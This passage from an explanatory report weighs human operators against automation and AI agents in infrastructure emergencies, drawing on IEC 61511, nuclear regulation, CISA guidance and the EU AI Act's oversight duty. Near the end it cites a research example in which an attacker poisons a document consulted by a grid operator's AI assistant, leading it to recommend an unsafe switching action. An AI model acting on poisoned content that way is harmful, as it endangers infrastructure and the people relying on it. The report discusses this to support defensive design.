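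The seventh episode may also have been more dangerous than the others. The model received the same water levels and its estimates did not get worse, so the level was probably no harder to predict. But more flooding could have trapped more trains even without a rise in overconfidence. Repeating the experiment with the same floods in a different order for each player could separate the two explanations.

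Even at their best, in the fifth episode, people chose the option with the better expected score in 49% of rounds, no better than tossing a coin. In the eighth episode they did so in 37%. The payment may have encouraged some of them to gamble, because the top-scoring half received $15 and the rest $5, so a player who was behind had little to lose by taking a risk.

Professional dispatchers might do better, since they have training, colleagues and procedures. They might also react more strongly to a disaster that killed people than players did to losing 50 points. Lou and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and recommend testing professionals in realistic simulators.

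The researchers suggest running a similar model alongside real dispatchers and alerting them when their decisions begin to diverge from the model's after an accident. This could help a dispatcher who has become too cautious. But people and the model disagreed on more than a third of decisions even when they agreed most, so the system would need a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The dispatcher might also be right to disagree in an unfamiliar flood, because the model relies only on its past experience.

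### AI agents as plant operators

The subway experiment compares people with software in the same emergency, but it does not show which would be the better dispatcher. Lou and colleagues report how accurate the model's estimates were and how often it agreed with people, but not how many trains it would have trapped. They also designed the model to imitate human memory, including its forgetting and limits, rather than to run a subway as well as possible.

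Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, has produced agents that do aim for the best result. The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which such agents keep a simulated power network running. In the 2020 competition, a software opponent disconnected power lines without warning, and the agents had to reroute the electricity before other lines overloaded. A 2021 competition also rewarded agents for warning a human operator when the agents were likely to lose control.

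These competitions test how agents respond to unexpected damage, an important part of running a grid in a disaster. They are weaker evidence about sensor failure, because the agents received accurate readings of the simulated network. The rankings compared the agents with one another rather than with human operators.

An agent based on a language model could use evidence that older automation does not use, such as the alarm log, the written procedures and a maintenance note about a loose instrument, to check whether the readings fit together. At Three Mile Island, an agent that connected the hot drain pipe with the flooded sump might have found the open valve much earlier. But it could also settle on a wrong explanation and interpret new evidence to fit it, as the crew did. Its general ability on other tasks does not show which it would do.

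None of the experiments described here gave AI agents and licensed operators the same plant, the same false readings and the same time to respond. The Halden simulation with two false level readings would be a good starting point, because researchers already know how crews performed in it. They could give an agent the same accident, displays and procedures, and count how often it flagged the level readings as suspect. They would also have to run accidents in which the readings were correct, since an agent that flagged every reading would pass the first test and then interfere with a healthy plant.

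Software costs much less to test than people. If an agent completed 3,000 independent simulated accidents without a failure, researchers could be 95% confident that its probability of failure in accidents of that kind was below about 1 in 1,000. The figure would apply only to the failures they had included, and 3,000 small variations on one accident would reveal little about how the agent would handle a different one.

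Copies of one agent would probably also share the same blind spots, as Waymo's cars do. Researchers would therefore need to test different agents together and measure how often they make the same mistake, as engineers measure common-cause failures among sensors.

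## How standards and regulators divide control between people and machines

Engineers and regulators have to assign control before experiments can settle whether people or machines handle it better. In the process industries, standards limit how far a designer may rely on an operator. Some newer nuclear reactors can go for days without human action, while older ones must have portable equipment that only people can connect. The rules for AI in infrastructure are less settled. The main international guidance is voluntary, and the European Union's duty of human oversight will not apply until December 2027.

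### The credit for answering an alarm

Refineries and chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic protection. Designers count the layers of protection between a fault and an accident and give each one a risk reduction factor. A layer that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reproduces the standard's 2003 guidance, allows a factor of up to 10 for an operator who answers an alarm.

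In return, the designer must document the correct response, show that the operator has enough time to carry it out, and make sure the operator is trained. If the alarm is meant to reduce the demands on the automatic protection, it also needs a suitable sensor that it does not share with the protection or with a control loop whose failure would cause the emergency.

Suppose a faulty level control would overfill a tank once in ten years. Automatic protection that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once in 1,000 years, and an alarm with a trained operator reduces it further, to once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same faulty sensor that caused the overfilling, it will not sound, and the rate returns to once in 1,000 years. By this reasoning, the operator who ran Taum Sauk's pumps remotely did not count as an additional safeguard, because the operator's display and the automatic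 stop used the same transmitters.

Ordinary automatic control is also limited, so the limit on people does not reflect a special distrust of them. Automatic control gets a factor of less than 10 as a layer of protection, and designers are not allowed to assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A designer who wants a larger factor has to meet the full standard, which usually means building separate automatic protection.

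The IEC (2016) has since revised the standard, but practitioners still commonly credit an operator with a tenfold reduction in risk. This figure is a convention, and *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) reports that some practitioners give operators no credit, while others claim more than tenfold. The Halden simulations suggest that no single figure can fit every situation, because the crews' success depended heavily on their instruments.

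*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the engineering firm Petro Solutions, advises crediting only one alarm per event as a protection layer in most cases, because the same operator at the same screen has to answer all of them. A local alarm with a separate operator may earn additional credit. A single operator can be a common cause of failure across several alarms, as the crew at Three Mile Island was when it misread one alarm after another.

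Three days before the Taum Sauk collapse, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and the separate high-level switch did not work. The investigation board recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

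### Removing the need to act

IEC 61511's introduction recommends an inherently safe design wherever practicable, with protective systems for the remaining risk. A vessel strong enough for the highest pressure its pumps can produce will not burst, even if its sensors are wrong. A large enough spillway would have protected Taum Sauk in a similar way.

Protection that relies on gravity or thick steel is usually better than choosing whether a person or a machine acts, because it does not depend on sensors, power or logic. A flood can disable all three together, so replacing an operator who fails one time in ten with automation that fails one time in 1,000 may reduce failures by less than a factor of 100.

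Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor applies this principle to cooling after shutdown. It can be cooled for 72 hours without mains electricity or any action by operators. Water reaches the reactor by gravity and natural circulation. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell, and water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and carries the heat away. Two AP1000s are running commercially at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, one since 2023 and the other since 2024.

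A rough calculation shows why this is feasible for three days. The reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. If decay heat averages 0.5% of that over 72 hours, or 17 megawatts, it can boil away

17 × 259,200 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 1,950,000 kilograms of water.

That is less than an Olympic swimming pool holds, so it can fit in a tank. But the building has to support the tank during an earthquake, which makes this kind of cooling very difficult to add to an existing plant.

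Passive cooling also depends on a few valves moving to the right position and staying there, and the isolation condenser's valves at Fukushima Daiichi did not do so. People still have to refill the AP1000's tank after 72 hours, but the design gives them that long to organise work that Daiichi's staff had to attempt within hours.

### Portable equipment and smaller crews

Older reactors need another solution. In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. It made the requirement a permanent regulation in 2019. Plants first rely on installed equipment, such as steam-driven pumps and batteries, then on portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and finally on equipment from elsewhere. The industry calls this strategy FLEX and keeps shared equipment in Memphis and Phoenix that it plans to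 deliver to any US plant within 24 hours.

With portable equipment, nobody has to predict which installed pump or switchboard a disaster will destroy, but the equipment always depends on people to move it, connect it and keep it fuelled. Plants prepared connection points in advance, so their crews should have to improvise less than Daini's staff did. They still have to reach those points through debris, and possibly radiation.

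US rules also set a minimum number of operators. A plant with one running reactor normally needs two licensed operators and two senior operators on each shift, with a licensed person at the controls at all times. Developers of passive reactors want smaller crews because operators would have less to do in an emergency. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by the company NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

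An earthquake would disturb all 12 reactors at once, so a shared crew could be overloaded, as Waymo's remote workers were. The plan is reasonable only because none of the reactors should need a quick response. The NRC applied similar reasoning in the Part 53 framework for advanced reactors that it proposed in October 2024. If safety did not depend on operators' actions, a company could use operators under a general licence, and the NRC would not license each one individually.

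In 2020, NRC staff listed remote operation among the policy questions that very small reactors would raise. A disaster may cut the communications link that a remote crew depends on, so the reactor has to be safe without the crew. If it is, people are most useful in an emergency for inspecting and repairing equipment, which a remote crew cannot do.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, wrote this voluntary guidance with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries.

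The agencies advise that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies are more open to simpler predictive models, which some local controllers already use to detect anomalies. LLMs are typically used in a company's business network, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

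The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of a plant unless a person is in the loop. They also want plants to fall back to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance drops below a threshold set by the plant owner. The agencies recognise that human approval is not enough by itself, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so they suggest adding safety limits and checks against other sensors.

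They warn, as Bainbridge did in 1983, that staff may lose manual skills, and recommend training people to check AI output with their own senses or with separate temperature, vibration and voltage readings. Operators at Taum Sauk lacked such independent evidence. The judgement about LLMs may become outdated as models improve, but the advice about independent evidence is likely to last longer, because a false reading can mislead even a very capable agent.

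### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include flood defences, although a storm surge barrier can protect millions of people.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect faults, interpret its output, and override it or stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

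The EU postponed these obligations shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The infrastructure rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

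The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its examples in *Critical Infrastructure* include AI that adjusts traffic lights and AI that measures water pressure. The guidelines exclude a system that warns grid operators of a coming outage, because it only advises them and other safeguards exist. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the test for infrastructure AI "narrow". Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says that putting a person in charge does not by itself exempt a system.

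The Commission's argument in the outage example, that a mistaken warning would not itself cause an outage, is weak because operators may act on the warning. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the flow from the injection pumps because of what the pressurizer gauge showed. Two of the Commission's other examples are also hard to reconcile, because the same product could fit both. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it merely gives an operator anomalies to check.

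Critics also doubt the duty itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn operators about over-reliance but does not decide how many screens each one watches. Operators do sometimes catch failures, as the first Lion Air crew did, so a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in objecting that there is no evidence that oversight works. But Article 14 does not set a success rate for overseers, whereas IEC 61511 sets one for automatic protection.

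### Proposals for bounded autonomy

Researchers have proposed more detailed divisions of control called "bounded autonomy", in which AI acts alone only within limits that people have set. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes.

| Mode | The person's role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
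| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Must approve an action first | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

Under the proposal, a plant would use several modes at once or switch between them. This fits much of the evidence from real events. Japan's trains braked automatically, while people at Daini decided which reactor to repair first. But the proposal does not solve the problem of recognising when to switch. At Taum Sauk, the controller continued routine operation until the bank broke. Requiring approval also works only if there are enough people to give it.

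*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines "bounded deployment" as an arrangement in which an AI system has only limited permissions and connections, people must approve certain actions, and staff can reverse what the system has done. In the paper's example, an attacker corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and the operator accepts it under time pressure. Human approval fails here because the operator has no independent reason to doubt the advice. A fixed limit on which switches can move together might still prevent the damage.

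Both works are academic proposals with no legal force. Sharma and Pursiainen argue, plausibly, that better AI cannot eliminate surprise, but they also accept that stress and overload impair people's judgement in a crisis. Experiments are still needed to show whether people or AI cope better with a particular surprise.

### What each choice costs

Most of these rules settle the same few trade-offs, and each option has a cost.

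| Choice | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when data are doubtful | Lost service, or danger if stopping is unsafe | Shinkansen trains brake when the power fails |
| Continue in a simpler mode | Less protection, and sudden work for people | Air France 447 after its speed readings failed |
| Install different kinds of sensor | More maintenance, and readings that disagree | Beznau's mechanical valve indicator |
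| Make override easy | Wrongful overrides | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| Restrict override | People cannot stop a wrong action | The first two seconds of the Qantas 72 dive |
| Keep staff and manual controls on site | Wages, training and exposure to danger | Portable equipment at US nuclear plants |
| Practise manual operation | Disruption and some added risk | The Maeslant barrier's yearly closure |

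If an unnecessary stop costs *S* and continuing into danger costs *D*, stopping is the better choice when the chance of danger exceeds *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*). Suppose an unneeded pump stop at Taum Sauk cost $20,000 (an invented figure) and the collapse cost only Ameren's first $40 million in clean-up payments. The threshold would be about one in 2,000, so doubtful level readings would easily justify a stop. The formula assumes that stopping is safe, and so does Article 14's requirement for a stop button. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to provide a simpler way to keep flying.

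For sensors and protection systems, IEC 61511's guidance favours variety over duplication. One of its examples is a protection system that fails about three times in 10,000 demands. Two identical copies share software, designers and maintenance staff, so some failures affect both. If 10% do, the pair fails about once in 33,000 demands, compared with about once in ten million if their failures were independent. If the second copy is replaced with a simple relay system that fails 25 times as often but shares only 1% of the first system's failures, the pair fails about once in 190,000 demands. The 10% and 1% are invented, but the example shows how a much less reliable backup can give better protection than an identical copy because it shares fewer failures with the first system.

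Suppose operators correctly override nine out of ten wrong automatic actions but also wrongly override one in 100 correct ones, and that leaving a wrong action in place does as much harm as overriding a correct one. Override then helps only if more than about 1.1% of the automatic actions are wrong. An emergency cooling system whose automatic actions are nearly always right should therefore be hard to switch off, while software like the original MCAS, which relied on a single vane, should be easy to switch off. Article 14 requires the ability to override but includes no safeguard against using it wrongly. The checks that nuclear crews now make before reducing injection are a better model, because they require independent evidence without making override impossible.

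Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five staff, once leave and training are included. At an assumed $100,000 each, that costs $500,000 a year, so $40 million would pay for 80 years. This supports having a properly equipped watchman at Taum Sauk. For hundreds of small sites, though, the money would usually be better spent on a better design or an independent automatic stop.

Regular manual practice maintains operators' skills but makes operation somewhat less smooth. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Practice on real equipment also creates opportunities for mistakes, as the test of the backup feedwater valves at Three Mile Island did, while practice in simulators avoids that danger.

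### The person who takes the blame

A company can meet a demand for human oversight by naming someone who has little chance of preventing an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argued that the nearest operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers. Her cases included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

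In 2018, a test car that Uber had equipped to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, and its failure to guard against their complacency.

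The case shows that a company can assign someone to watch a system that usually works, a task people are known to do badly, and then leave that person with most of the legal consequences. It does not show that operators are blameless, since the driver had a real chance to prevent the crash.

The objection is weaker where operators have the power to help, as the Maeslant barrier's staff do. IEC 61511's conditions can be used to test whether operators of other systems have a separate source of information, enough time, a written response and training for it. A company should not expect an operator to take responsibility for an accident if that person was too poorly equipped to be included in the risk calculation.
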